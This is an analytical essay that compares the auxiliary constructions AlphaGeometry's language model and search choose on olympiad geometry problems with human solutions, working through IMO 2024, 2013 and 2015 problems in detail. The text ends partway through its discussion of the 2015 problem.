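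Harmonic's *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0* reports that the AI company used a further developed version of the engine on the second problem of IMO 2025. Even with these improvements, the engine needs an AI model to supply points when its own deductions run out.

### What makes a point useful

An added point is useful in AlphaGeometry if it lets the engine apply rules it couldn't apply before. In the quadrilateral problem, adding P lets the engine apply the midpoint rule twice. Human contestants add P for the same reason, because the engine's midpoint rule is a theorem they also use.

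A point that makes sense to a person may not help the engine. Problem 1 of IMO 2008 has three circles through the orthocentre H of a triangle, each centred at the midpoint of a side. Each circle meets the side it is centred on at two points, and the task is to prove that all six points lie on one circle. AlphaGeometry 1 solved only half of a two-part version of this problem. Sicca and colleagues then supplied four auxiliary points by hand. Three were the reflections of H in the lines joining the midpoints of the sides, and the fourth was the centre of the circle through three of the six points.

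With AlphaGeometry 1's original rules, the engine still found no proof. Given the same four points, it succeeded after Sicca and colleagues added two simple rules about circles. One is that a fourth point on a circle is as far from the centre as the other three, a fact that a person would hardly notice using.

This is strong evidence, though from a single problem, that a point's usefulness depends on the rules available. Trinh and colleagues argue more generally that strategies for adding points must depend on the details of the engine that will use them. They also say that AlphaGeometry works with a much lower-level toolkit than people do. A language model trained with that engine should therefore learn to suggest points that suit it, and some of them may look odd to someone with better tools.

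The rules contain a lot of knowledge about geometry, but no explicit model of how people think. Koedinger and Anderson designed their computer model to predict which steps a skilled solver would mention while planning. AlphaGeometry's engine instead derives everything it can, including many facts that a contestant would ignore, and removes the unnecessary steps afterwards.

This kind of program does follow people in a weaker sense. *Rule Based Geometry Automated Theorem Provers for Geometry* (2022) suggests that with suitable rules, working forward from the given facts can mimic the way teachers expect a student to develop a proof. But an expected proof doesn't record how a student finds one, and it is least informative about how the student thinks of a new point.

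Besides their 75 rules, Chou and colleagues supplied 18 rules of thumb for adding points. When OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, for example, one rule of thumb is to extend AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA, which makes ABC an isosceles triangle with a right angle at B. AlphaGeometry leaves out these rules of thumb.

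## How the language model learns and searches for points

AlphaGeometry adds points using a language model instead of rules of thumb. The model learned to do this from theorems whose proofs use a point the theorem doesn't mention. A computer can generate these examples without a method for choosing good points, because it builds the whole figure first and then works out which points are auxiliary.

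### From a random figure to a theorem

The Nature paper *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* illustrates the procedure with the altitudes of a triangle. It can go as follows:

1. The program builds a random figure. It starts with a triangle ABC and adds a point H such that BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. It then adds D, where BH meets AC, and E, where CH meets AB.
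2. The deduction engine derives every fact it can, for example that B, C, D and E lie on one circle and that HA is perpendicular to BC.
3. The program picks one of these facts, say that HA is perpendicular to BC.
4. It traces the fact back through the steps that led to it, until it reaches the parts of the original figure that the proof needs. This is the traceback.
5. It sorts the points. The proof uses D and E, but the program can construct A, B, C and H without them. So it leaves D and E out of the statement and puts them at the start of the proof.

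The resulting theorem is that if BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB, then HA is perpendicular to BC. In an acute triangle, a proof can use the right angles at D and E, which put B, C, D and E on one circle and A, E, H and D on another. From the second circle, ∠DAH = ∠DEH. This is the same angle as ∠DEC, which equals ∠DBC by the first circle. Triangle DBC has a right angle at D, so ∠DBC = 90° − ∠C. AH therefore makes an angle of 90° − ∠C with AC, so it meets BC at a right angle.

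Whether a point counts as auxiliary depends on which fact the program picks and the order in which it builds the points. If it picks the fact that B, C, D and E lie on one circle, D and E are part of the statement, so they aren't auxiliary. If it had built D and E first and then defined H as the intersection of BD and CE, it would need D and E to describe H, so neither would be auxiliary. An auxiliary point isn't necessarily one that a solver would find hard to think of.

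Each training example is a line of text that lists the given conditions, then the goal, then the proof. The language model learns to predict how the text continues. Given a new problem, it can continue with a construction because many of the proofs it was trained on start with one.

Trinh and colleagues generated nearly 1 billion random sets of conditions, using 100,000 processors for 72 hours. This produced about 500 million proofs, or 100 million after they removed duplicates. The longest proof has 247 steps and two auxiliary constructions, but only about 0.05% of the proofs are longer than AlphaGeometry 1's average proof of a test problem. If length is a fair guide to difficulty, the model learned mainly from theorems much easier than those at the IMO.

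In the larger set that Chervonyi and colleagues generated for AlphaGeometry2, half of the theorems had auxiliary points, compared with 9% for AlphaGeometry 1. The random figures were up to twice as large, and some proofs had ten times as many steps. The set also included theorems about movement, such as "when X moves, Z stays on a fixed circle". Proving such a theorem requires identifying the circle, and the auxiliary points can be three fixed points on it. Contestants have the same difficulty, and usually have to guess the circle before proving anything about it.

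### Removing points the proof doesn't need

The traceback searches for the smallest set of facts that justifies each step. When several points lie on one line or circle, finding that set would take too long, so the program uses a good set that may not be the smallest.

A proof can be longer than necessary even when every step is efficient. Trinh and colleagues found that many synthetic proofs contained auxiliary points that had little to do with the argument, so they had the program remove each possible subset of the auxiliary points, rerun the engine on what was left, and keep the smallest proof that still worked.

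The altitude theorem shows why this pruning is necessary. In the notes accompanying AlphaGeometry 1's code, Google DeepMind shows the program proving it in nine steps with just one of the two extra points. In the notation above, the program adds D, where BH meets AC. Triangles DAB and DHC are similar, so DA:DH = DB:DC. Triangles DAH and DBC are therefore also similar. A quarter turn about D takes the directions of DA and DH to those of DB and DC, so AH is perpendicular to BC. The proof doesn't need E, so pruning should remove it. The Nature paper's illustration, which has both points, probably shows the theorem before pruning.

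Trying to remove every subset of the auxiliary points quickly becomes slow, since ten points have 1,023 non-empty subsets. AlphaGeometry2 goes through the points once, from the last constructed to the first, and drops each one that the engine can complete the proof without, so ten points need only ten checks. The proof needs every point that remains, but removing different points might have left a smaller set.

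AlphaGeometry 1 also prunes each proof it finds for a test problem, so its published proofs leave out points that it added during the search but didn't need. Its engine should therefore need all three midpoints in its proof of the 2015 problem, including the one that the proof doesn't use until step 103.

Tracing a proof can also reveal an unnecessary condition in the problem. In the translated version of the first problem of IMO 2004, O is the midpoint of BC, and the goal is to prove that P, B and C lie on one line. AlphaGeometry 1's proof never uses the fact that O is a midpoint, so it proves a more general theorem. The original problem also requires P to lie between B and C, which the general theorem doesn't guarantee.

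### Theorems that nobody chose

Trinh and colleagues see an advantage in most synthetic theorems lacking symmetry, because the data cover figures that people's sense of beauty would exclude. Problem setters choose facts worth proving, and tend to prefer short statements, balanced figures and conclusions that aren't obvious. AlphaGeometry's training data can include any fact the engine derives, however dull, so human taste still affects the list of constructions but not the choice of theorems.

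Symmetry can help solvers choose which points to add. In Pólya's perimeter problem, the solver adds D and E as a pair because the two sides that meet at A play the same role. An asymmetric figure offers no such hint, so a model trained mostly on asymmetric figures has fewer chances to learn to use symmetry this way.

Pruning has a similar effect because it deletes one point of a symmetrical pair when the other is enough for the engine. A person proving the altitude theorem might well draw all three altitudes, but the program's proof keeps the foot of only one. A lopsided construction in a machine proof may therefore be only half of what a person would have drawn.

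In the hobbyist project *AG4Masses*, huolongguo10 argues that training on random problems makes a system good at random problems, but people judge it on problems designed by humans. To fix this, huolongguo10 proposes further training on about 10,000 human problems with known auxiliary points.

In tests of AlphaGeometry 1 on ordinary computers, the model seemed to favor midpoints and reflections. One test used a version of Ceva's theorem, which concerns the ratios in which three lines through one point divide a triangle's sides. A common proof draws a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side and adds two points on it. Parallel lines are a natural choice because they create similar triangles, but only about 10% of the model's suggestions involved them. The program found no proof after trying more than 10,000 figures.

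This was one person's experiment, and the theorem had to be reworded because AlphaGeometry 1 can't express a product of three ratios. Still, it illustrates that a model can strongly favor certain constructions without having learned to do so from people's solutions. The preference for midpoints and reflections may come from the construction list or from what the engine can easily use.

Other developers have reintroduced some selection. *GenesisGeo* (2025) describes a system that generates data by the same method but filters out low-quality conclusions, which requires somebody to decide what makes a theorem worth learning from. The system solved 24 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 with one language model and 26 with two.

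### Learning what the engine can use

During pretraining, AlphaGeometry 1's language model learned from all 100 million proofs, including the 91 million without auxiliary points. During fine-tuning, it learned only from the 9 million with auxiliary points. Trinh and colleagues also tested versions that skipped one stage or used less data. The last column below leaves out the 14 problems that the engine solves alone.

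| Version | Problems solved, out of 30 | Solved with added points |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 25 | 11 |
| Without fine-tuning | 23 | 9 |
| Without pretraining | 21 | 7 |
| With 20% of the training data | 21 | 7 |
| Engine alone | 14 | 0 |

Skipping pretraining caused the bigger drop in performance, even though most of the pretraining proofs add no points. Trinh and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the engine's deductions makes the model better at choosing points. This is plausible, since proofs without added points show what the engine can deduce from the points it already has.

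The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, though. The model without pretraining was trained on far fewer examples, for 1 million steps instead of 11 million. The version with a fifth of the data also solved 21 problems, so less training of any kind may explain part of the loss. A better test would replace the missing deduction proofs with an equal amount of other training. The differences are also small, two to four problems on a single test set.

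Chervonyi and colleagues asked AlphaGeometry2's language models to write entire proofs without the engine. The models couldn't finish any, but most of their steps were correct, and they made few grammatical errors in the formal language. They had evidently learned a good deal about how the engine's proofs work.

General mathematical knowledge was much less useful in an earlier test. Trinh and colleagues gave GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, detailed instructions and worked examples, and had it suggest points to AlphaGeometry 1's engine. Together they solved 15 problems, one more than the engine alone. GPT-4 was far weaker than today's general models, so the result doesn't show how well they would do.

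AlphaGeometry2 replaced the two-stage training with a single stage on all the synthetic data. A model first trained on human mathematics did about as well by itself as one trained from scratch.

### Searching through thousands of figures

At test time, AlphaGeometry 1 uses beam search to explore many sets of added points. The language model suggests 32 constructions for the original figure, and the engine tries each one. If none leads to a proof, the model suggests 32 more for each enlarged figure. The program keeps only the 512 highest-scoring figures after each round and searches for at most 16 rounds.

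The first round tests up to 32 figures, the second up to 1,024, and each later round up to 16,384. The program can therefore run the engine about 230,000 times on a problem it never solves. The code's documentation recommends four graphics processors and 250 ordinary processors to finish within IMO time limits.

The scores measure the probability the language model assigns to the text of each construction, not how close the engine came to a proof. A contestant who adds a point and finds an unexpected pair of similar triangles has a good reason to keep the point, but in AlphaGeometry 1 a figure's score doesn't rise when the engine finds such a pair.

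Google DeepMind ran a small version of the search on the altitude theorem, with two suggestions per figure. The engine failed at first. The model then suggested the point D from the short proof above, with a score of −1.10, and a second point, with a score of −1.19, whose distance from C equals AB and whose distance from B equals AC. The program tried D first because its score was higher, found the proof and stopped.

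The second suggestion had some merit. One of the two points that fit its description completes a parallelogram with A, B and C. A well-known proof of the altitude theorem adds three such points. They form a larger triangle, and the altitudes of ABC are the perpendicular bisectors of its sides. The two suggestions' scores were so close that a slightly different model could have tried the second one first.

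AlphaGeometry 1 doesn't always need a large search. It still solved 21 problems when it kept only 8 figures per round instead of 512, and it solved the same number with 512 figures but only two rounds. Each round adds one point, so at least seven of the 11 problems that needed the language model's help can be solved with at most two added points.

For AlphaGeometry2, the best settings for a single search were 128 figures per round and four rounds, again with 32 suggestions per figure. A search with these settings solved 38 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, and neither a larger beam nor more suggestions helped. The full system solved 42 by running different kinds of search in parallel, with several language models. In one kind, the model can add several points at once. In another, the program makes the model begin with a particular type of condition, such as equal lengths or perpendicular lines,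 so that the search also tries constructions the model would rarely suggest.

If one of AlphaGeometry2's searches adds a point that lets the engine prove something new about the original figure, the program stores that fact for the other searches, even if the point doesn't lead to a full proof. Contestants benefit similarly when an abandoned idea leaves them with a useful lemma.

### How often the first suggestion works

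In its announcement of AlphaGeometry 1, Google DeepMind wrote that language models "can quickly predict potentially useful constructs", but these predictions are often not enough without a search. Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry2's language models without the search on 26 IMO problems that require auxiliary constructions. A model's single most likely answer was enough for two problems. With 32 varied answers, it was enough for nine, and the other 17 needed the search.

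A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks one other than the most likely. At low temperatures, the model's 32 answers were too similar to be of much use, while at high temperatures more of them broke the rules of the formal language.

A published construction has therefore usually come after many failed ones. The number of attempts varies greatly between problems. In huolongguo10's tests, AlphaGeometry 1 needed three attempts to prove that triangle ABE is equilateral if E is a point inside a square ABCD with ∠CDE = ∠ECD = 15°. It needed around 360 for a hard version of Napoleon's theorem, which is about the equilateral triangles drawn on a triangle's sides. Some other classic problems were still unsolved after thousands of attempts.

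huolongguo10 estimates that people typically try fewer than 100 figures, but gives no source. The time limit suggests that the true number for contestants is much lower. An IMO paper allows an average of 90 minutes per problem, so 100 figures would leave 54 seconds to draw and examine each one, with no time to write the solution. Contestants must reject most bad points before drawing them, or never think of them at all. AlphaGeometry can afford to be less selective because its engine checks each figure so quickly.

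When people say a contestant "saw" a point, they usually mean that the contestant thought of it early and had some idea why it would help. A proof found by search doesn't show that this happened, and it looks the same whether the point was the model's first choice or one of its last. Neither version of AlphaGeometry learns from its attempts at the test problems, even when the engine finds a proof.

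Two other results suggest that the search deserves much of the credit. Duan, Liang and colleagues found in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* that even randomly chosen points can bring a geometry program to silver-medal level. After only 250 training steps, one of AlphaGeometry2's language models, combined with the engine and a single search, solved 27 of the 50 problems, the same number that AlphaGeometry 1 solves with its fully trained model.

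The language model does help find useful constructions. On the two problems where its most likely answer was enough, it picked one from infinitely many possibilities without any search. With a single search, AlphaGeometry2 went from solving 27 problems to 38 as its language model continued to train. One could measure how readily the model suggests a particular point by sampling many suggestions and counting how often that point appears. That count would be more informative than the finished proof, but it wouldn't show whether the model had anything like a person's reason for choosing the point.

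The language model doesn't need an image of the diagram. Chervonyi and colleagues trained versions that received one along with the text. Used alone, these solved no more IMO problems than text-only versions, but their suggestions were different enough to help the combined system. The researchers suspect that IMO diagrams are too crowded for the model to interpret well.

### Working backwards from the goal

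AlphaGeometry 1's language model receives the problem and any points already added, but not the facts that the engine has derived. It has to suggest a point without knowing where the engine got stuck. AlphaGeometry2 gives its model this information in what Chervonyi and colleagues call the analysis string, which lists three groups of facts:

- facts that the engine can derive from the given conditions
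- further facts that it can derive if it assumes that the goal is true
- further facts that hold numerically in the diagram, but that the engine can't derive even with that assumption

The phantom-point problem from the section on human solvers shows how the second group could help. The bisector of angle A in triangle ABC meets the perpendicular bisector of BC at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on the circumcircle. The engine can derive XB = XC and ∠BAX = ∠XAC on its own. If it also assumes that A, B, C and X lie on one circle, it gets ∠XAC = ∠XBC, because both angles stand on the chord XC.

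This new fact would also prove the goal, since equal angles on the same side of a chord put the four points on one circle. So a contestant could try to prove ∠XAC = ∠XBC instead, and look for a point that helps. People often work backwards like this, assuming what they want to prove and looking for a consequence that also implies it.

The facts in the third group are like those a contestant notices in an accurate drawing. For example, three points may appear to lie on a line when nothing derived so far explains why. Such a gap can suggest where to add an auxiliary construction.

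AlphaGeometry2 works backwards only in part. The engine assumes the goal and passes the consequences to the language model, which then has more text to base its suggestion on, but the program doesn't choose one of these consequences as a new goal. Chervonyi and colleagues also changed the training data, the models and the search, so it is hard to say how much the analysis string contributed to the better results.

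huolongguo10 proposed a fuller version of the idea for AlphaGeometry 1. The engine would assume the conclusion, list the consequences, and then test whether each one was enough to prove the conclusion. The language model would search for points that help to prove one of those instead. The argument for this is that people who set problems usually make them as general as possible, so that what follows from the conclusion often implies it too. The extra engine runs would take time, however, and the search would have to save at least as much to make the change worthwhile.

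## Two problems solved with one added point, beside human solutions

When AlphaGeometry2 solves a problem by adding a single point, there is only one choice to compare with human practice. Chervonyi and colleagues discuss two such solutions in their journal paper and find both points remarkable. They write that a contestant would typically use calculation on Problem 4 of IMO 2024, and they call the program's point on Problem 3 of IMO 2013 "highly unconventional". We can check both claims because people have published solutions to both problems and the geometry is short enough to work through.

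### The 2024 problem

Triangle ABC has AB < AC < BC and incentre I. The other tangent to the incircle parallel to AC meets BC at X. Similarly, the other tangent parallel to AB meets BC at Y. The line AI meets the circumcircle again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The problem is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

The angle KIL is awkward because angle bisectors define I, while K and L depend on lengths. Chervonyi and colleagues remark that midpoints and the incentre usually don't go well together. Someone chasing angles can't express ∠KIL in terms of the angles of ABC.

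Chen's *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024), which credit the problem to Dominik Burek of Poland, give a proof that adds one point, T, the reflection of A in I. With the details filled in, it goes as follows:

1. I is now the midpoint of AT. Since L is the midpoint of AB, IL is parallel to TB. Likewise, IK is parallel to TC. So ∠KIL = ∠CTB, and the solver can forget about K and L.
2. Reflection in I takes the incircle to itself, so it takes AB and AC to the other two tangents in the problem. Those tangents therefore meet at T, which means that TX is parallel to AC and TY is parallel to AB.
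3. Because of the parallel lines, ∠TXC = ∠BCA. The angles BCA and BPA stand on the same chord AB, so ∠TXC = ∠BPT, and B, X, T and P lie on one circle. In the same way, C, Y, T and P lie on one circle.
4. The first circle gives ∠PXB = ∠PTB, so ∠PXY = ∠ATB. The second gives ∠PYX = ∠ATC. These two angles add up to ∠CTB.
5. The angles of triangle PXY add up to 180°, so ∠YPX = 180° − ∠CTB = 180° − ∠KIL.

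Chen describes T as "the most important point to add", because it gets rid of K and L. Adding T also solves the difficulty Chervonyi and colleagues point out, because it makes the incentre a midpoint too.

Chen wrote the proof up afterwards, so it can't show when a solver would think of T. David's (2024) blog post, *IMO 2024 Livesolve (Day 2)*, is a better record because it lists the ideas he and at least one other person had while working on the problem, including some that failed. They spent 25 minutes drawing the figure in GeoGebra, a geometry program. They first noticed that the two tangents meet on AI. They then extended AI past I to twice its length to get a new point, which is T under another name. David calls this step "the obvious thing to do" to eliminate the midpoints.

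T was a motivated choice, made well before they had a proof. They then tried another construction, with lines through B and C parallel to PX and PY, but decided it probably wouldn't work. They also wondered whether K, X and P were collinear, but those points weren't. Only "after staring for a while" did they see the two circles.

### The foot of a perpendicular

AlphaGeometry2 added a different point, E, the foot of the perpendicular from A to line BI. It found its proof within 19 seconds of receiving the translated problem, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The proof earned full marks.

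The right angle at E gives L something to do. In a right-angled triangle, the midpoint of the longest side is equally far from all three corners, so LA = LB = LE. Google DeepMind and the journal paper both stress this role, along with two pairs of similar triangles that E creates:

- Triangles ABE and YBI are similar. Both have half of ∠B at B. The first has a right angle at E and the second at I, since BI and YI bisect the angles that the line BC makes with two parallel lines.
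- Triangles ALE and IPC are similar. Both have two equal sides, LA = LE and PI = PC, and the angle between those sides is ∠B in each.

The equality PI = PC comes from a standard figure. P is the midpoint of the arc BC that doesn't contain A, so it is the centre of a circle through B, C, the incentre and the excentre opposite A. Cut the Knot's *Finding the Circumradius of the Excentral Triangle* uses this "beautiful property".

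The aim is then to prove that triangle ALI is similar to triangle CPX, and triangle AKI to triangle BPY. Both pairs already have an angle of ∠A/2 in common, at A and C in the first and at A and B in the second, so it is enough to match the ratios of the sides next to that angle. Chervonyi and colleagues say only that ratio chasing does this. One way to fill in the details is:

1. Triangles AEI and CIX both have a right angle and an angle of ∠C/2, so AI:AE = CX:CI.
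2. From the similar triangles ALE and IPC, AL:AE = CP:CI.
3. Dividing the first equation by the second gives AI:AL = CX:CP. So triangles ALI and CPX are similar, and ∠AIL = ∠CXP.
4. For the other pair, triangles ABE and YBI give BY:YI = AB:AE. Since AB = 2AL and BP = CP, step 2 turns this into BY:BP = 2YI:CI.
5. Triangles CYI and CIA are similar, so YI:CI = AI:AC. Therefore BY:BP = 2AI:AC = AI:AK. So triangles AKI and BPY are similar, and ∠AIK = ∠BYP.
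6. Adding the two angles gives ∠KIL = ∠CXP + ∠BYP, which is 180° − ∠YPX.

The journal paper prints the angle in step 3 as ∠CPX, which must be a slip for ∠CXP. If AB = 13, AC = 14 and BC = 15, then ∠AIL and ∠CXP are both about 63.4°, but ∠CPX is about 82.9°. The similar triangles that the paper names also give ∠CXP.

E is a more familiar point than its description suggests, though less familiar than a midpoint. Since BI bisects the angle at B, reflecting A in BI gives a point A′ on the line BC, and E is the midpoint of AA′. L, E and K are therefore the midpoints of AB, AA′ and AC, all halfway between A and the line BC, so E lies on the midline KL. E also lies on the line through the points where the incircle touches BC and CA. Any contestant would know what the foot of a perpendicular is, and one who had met these facts before would recognise the configuration.

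E is harder to motivate than T. A solver might notice the right angle between BI and IY and look for another right-angled triangle with the same angle at B. Or the solver might want a circle centred at L and add a third point where that circle meets the bisector. Both reasons are reasonable, but they are easier to think of after seeing the proof, and David's log contains nothing like them. E also helps directly only with L and needs extra ratios to help with K, while T deals with both midpoints at once.

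The two halves of the proof differ because the program draws only one perpendicular. The problem is symmetric in B and C, apart from the condition AB < AC. A person using this idea would probably draw both E and F, the foot of the perpendicular from A to CI. Steps 1 to 3 would then prove the first similarity using E, and the same steps with the letters exchanged would prove the second using F. By drawing only E, the program uses one fewer point but needs the less obvious steps 4 and 5. T needs no counterpart because it lies on AI and doesn't move when B and C are exchanged.

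A reader can still follow the finished argument and see what each pair of triangles is for and why E was added. Chen's proof is easier because it uses T mainly in the first step, and the rest is a short angle chase. That proof uses only midpoints, parallel lines and circles, so AlphaGeometry2's engine could probably have completed it too if the search had tried T first.

### Whether contestants would calculate

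According to Chervonyi and colleagues, a human contestant would typically solve the 2024 problem with "trigonometry, complex numbers or other computational methods". They don't cite contestants' papers or count the methods used.

Calculation does work well here. The two similarities that finish the machine's proof, ALI with CPX and AKI with BPY, don't mention E at all. A contestant who spots them can prove them from lengths. Write a, b and c for the sides opposite A, B and C, and s for half the perimeter:

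1. The distance from A to the points where the incircle touches AB and AC is s − a, so AI = (s − a)/cos(A/2). Also AL = c/2.
2. The tangent through X cuts off a small triangle at B, similar to ABC with ratio (s − b)/s. So BX = a(s − b)/s, which leaves CX = ab/s.
3. P is on the perpendicular bisector of BC and ∠PCB = ∠A/2, so CP = a/(2 cos(A/2)).
4. Therefore AI/AL = CX/CP exactly when cos²(A/2) = s(s − a)/(bc), which is a standard formula for half an angle.

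Exchanging B and C proves the other similarity. This solution needs no auxiliary point and is about as short as the one with T. The engine has no half-angle formula, so it uses E to get the same relation between lengths from similar triangles.

The claim is right that computation is a reasonable approach, but the evidence doesn't support the word "typically". Chen's notes, which draw on his own work, the organisers' solutions and other people's solutions, present the proof with T for this problem. David's group, working separately, considered the same point obvious. Neither source records how most contestants solved the problem in the exam, and David's group had a computer drawing. But one experienced solver calls T the most important point and another calls it obvious, so it was hardly out of reach for people trained in olympiad geometry. In this case, T is a more natural point than the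 machine's.

### The 2013 problem

In the other problem, the excircle of triangle ABC opposite A touches side BC at A₁, and the excircles opposite B and C touch CA at B₁ and AB at C₁. The centre O₁ of the circle through A₁, B₁ and C₁ lies on the circumcircle of ABC. The task is to prove that ABC has a right angle. AoPS Wiki's *2013 IMO Problems/Problem 3* names Alexander Polyansky of Russia as the proposer.

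IMO 2013 Problem 3 had a reputation for being hard to solve without calculation. Wolstenholme (2014), in *IMO 2013 #3*, a post on an Art of Problem Solving blog, put the circumcircle in the complex plane and worked out the coordinates of the three touching points, after warning readers that "this is not going to be fun". The next day he returned to the problem in *IMO 2013 #3 Revisited* (2014), explaining that he hadn't looked for a classical proof the first time, because he had heard it was a massive challenge.

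His new solution begins with a "key synthetic observation" that O₁ must be the midpoint of the circumcircle arc that joins two vertices of the triangle and passes through the third. He then finishes with a much simpler calculation in complex numbers. In a forum thread started by liberator (2016), *Right-angled triangle if circumcentre is on circle*, another user, joshualiu315, gives a proof that also introduces an arc midpoint at the start. It takes ∠ABC as the largest angle and then names the midpoint of arc ABC.

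The reason for doing so is a small lemma: the midpoint D of the arc AB that contains C is equally far from A₁ and B₁. Since D is the midpoint of the arc, DA = DB. Also, AB₁ = BA₁, because each is half the perimeter minus AB. The angles DAC and DBC are equal because they stand on the same chord DC. Triangles DAB₁ and DBA₁ are therefore congruent, so DB₁ = DA₁.

The same argument applies to the other two corners. Let Q be the midpoint of the arc BC that contains A, and R the midpoint of the arc CA that contains B. Then Q is equally far from B₁ and C₁, and R is equally far from C₁ and A₁. Each of the three arc midpoints lies on the perpendicular bisector of one side of triangle A₁B₁C₁, and O₁ lies on all three bisectors.

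With all three arc midpoints, the problem has a proof without coordinates:

1. O₁ is on the circumcircle of ABC, so it is outside triangle A₁B₁C₁, which must have an obtuse angle. Suppose that this angle is at A₁. Then O₁ is on the same side of B₁C₁ as A.
2. The perpendicular bisector of B₁C₁ crosses the circumcircle twice, once on each side of B₁C₁. The crossing on A's side is Q, so O₁ = Q.
3. The lemma's congruent triangles now give ∠B₁O₁C₁ = ∠BO₁C = ∠A. Since O₁ is the centre of the circle through A₁, B₁ and C₁, the obtuse angle B₁A₁C₁ is 180° − ∠A/2.
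4. O₁R is perpendicular to A₁C₁, and O₁D is perpendicular to A₁B₁. Angles in the circumcircle show that O₁R and O₁D meet at 90° − ∠A/2, so the obtuse angle B₁A₁C₁ is also 90° + ∠A/2.
5. The two expressions are equal only if ∠A = 90°.

Step 2 resembles a phantom-point argument, with Q as the phantom point.

### The program's single arc midpoint

AlphaGeometry2 adds D but not R. Chervonyi and colleagues describe its proof through two pairs of similar triangles, O₁C₁B₁ with O₁BC and DA₁B₁ with DBA. The lemma produces the same triangles at Q and D, so the program's proof uses the same facts as the symmetrical one.

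It then goes in a different direction, by showing that B, A₁, D and Iₐ lie on one circle, where Iₐ is the excentre opposite A. The following steps fill in the outline:

1. O₁ and D are both equally far from A₁ and B₁, so O₁D is perpendicular to A₁B₁.
2. O₁ and D are the midpoints of the arcs through A and C, and an angle chase shows that the line joining them is parallel to BIₐ, the outer bisector at B. So A₁B₁ is parallel to the inner bisector, and ∠CA₁B₁ = ∠B/2.
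3. Triangle DA₁B₁ has two equal sides and the angle ∠C between them, so ∠DA₁B₁ = 90° − ∠C/2. Subtracting ∠CA₁B₁ leaves ∠DA₁C = ∠A/2.
4. The radius A₁Iₐ is perpendicular to BC, so ∠DA₁Iₐ = 90° − ∠A/2. The angle DBIₐ has the same size, which puts B, A₁, D and Iₐ on one circle.
5. In that circle, ∠BDIₐ = ∠BA₁Iₐ = 90°.
6. D is also the centre of the circle through A, B and the excentres opposite A and B. So DB = DIₐ, and triangle DBIₐ has two angles of 90° − ∠A/2. The remaining angle, BDIₐ, is therefore ∠A, so ∠A = 90°.

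The last step shows why, as noted in the journal paper, the four points lie on one circle only if AB and AC are perpendicular. ∠BDIₐ equals ∠A in any triangle, and it must be a right angle for the points to lie on one circle.

D's connection with the excentres corresponds to the property that gave PI = PC in the 2024 problem, where the midpoint of the arc that misses a corner was the centre of a circle through the incentre and an excentre. D is the midpoint of the arc that contains a corner, and it is the centre of a circle through two excentres. This makes it a very reasonable point to consider in a problem about excircles.

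### A mislabelled arc

The journal paper defines D as the midpoint of "arc ABC containing B", which would be the point R. This conflicts with the similar triangles DA₁B₁ and DBA that the paper also describes, which require DA = DB, because R is equally far from A and C.

A 3-4-5 triangle with A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 4) is enough to settle the question. The excircles touch its sides at A₁ = (1.2, 2.4), B₁ = (0, 3) and C₁ = (2, 0). The circle through those points has its centre at (−0.5, 0.5), which is on the circumcircle of ABC, as the problem requires. The excentre Iₐ is (6, 6), and the circle through B, A₁ and Iₐ has centre (4.5, 3) and squared radius 11.25.

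| Point | Coordinates | Squared distance from (4.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| B | (3, 0) | 11.25 |
| A₁ | (1.2, 2.4) | 11.25 |
| Iₐ | (6, 6) | 11.25 |
| Midpoint of arc AB through C | (1.5, 4.5) | 11.25 |
| Midpoint of arc CA through B | (4, 2) | 1.25 |

The program's point is therefore the midpoint of the arc AB that contains C. The mistake doesn't affect the proof. R would work just as well if B and C were swapped throughout, and the circle would then pass through C instead of B.

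### How unconventional the point is

Chervonyi and colleagues are right that D is "non-symmetric", which is their reason for calling it unconventional. B and C play the same role in the problem once a solver knows that O₁ is the arc midpoint for A, so someone who draws the arc midpoint for C has the same reason to draw the one for B. A solver who followed Pólya's advice to treat matching parts of a problem in the same way would draw both R and D, as in the symmetrical proof.

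But D is a familiar kind of point, the midpoint of an arc. Wolstenholme and joshualiu315 both used an arc midpoint on this problem, though a different one, which coincides with O₁. The step from their midpoint to D is small, because the lemma that identifies O₁ also holds at the other two corners. A solver also has a reason to add D before finding the whole proof, because the touching points give AB₁ = BA₁, the arc midpoint gives DA = DB, and together these equalities lead to congruent triangles.

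A contestant might still hesitate to draw only one of a matching pair, especially without knowing that one would be enough. AlphaGeometry2 doesn't have the habit of drawing both. Its proof is concise and quite readable, since D serves a clear purpose in each part of the argument.

Counting only one added point is slightly generous to AlphaGeometry, because its proof uses at least two points that the contest problem doesn't mention, D and Iₐ. The problem mentions excircles but not their centres, so a contestant who used Iₐ would be adding a point to the figure. In the journal paper's diagram, all three excentres appear but only D is counted as an auxiliary construction. AlphaGeometry describes circles through points, so the excentres presumably came with the translated problem.

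## Problems solved with several added points, beside human solutions

On harder problems, AlphaGeometry often needs several auxiliary points, so a comparison with human solutions has to cover how the points work together as well as what each one is. The developers discuss three such solutions: Problem 3 of IMO 2015, with three added points, Problem 3 of IMO 2014, with four, and the seventh geometry problem on the 2009 IMO shortlist, with thirteen. They chose the first to illustrate their method and the other two because they found them impressive, so these three can't be treated as typical of the program's solutions.

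### Three midpoints at IMO 2015

In the 2015 problem, ABC is an acute triangle with AB > AC and orthocentre H. F is the foot of the altitude from A, and M is the midpoint of BC. Q and K are points on the circumcircle with ∠HQA = ∠HKQ = 90°, and A, B, C, K and Q are all different and lie on the circle in this order. The task is to prove that the circles KQH and FKM touch. Art of Problem Solving's *2015 IMO Shortlist* (2020) credits the problem to Ukraine.

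Many human solutions start by showing that Q, H and M lie on one line. In *Problem3*, a forum thread started by samithayohan (2015), the user Shreyasharma does this by reflecting H in M to get H′. BHCH′ is a parallelogram, so CH′ is parallel to BH and therefore perpendicular to AC. Similarly, BH′ is perpendicular to AB. AH′ is therefore a diameter of the circumcircle, and ∠AQH′ = 90°. Since ∠AQH is also 90°, Q, H and H′ lie on one line, which contains M.

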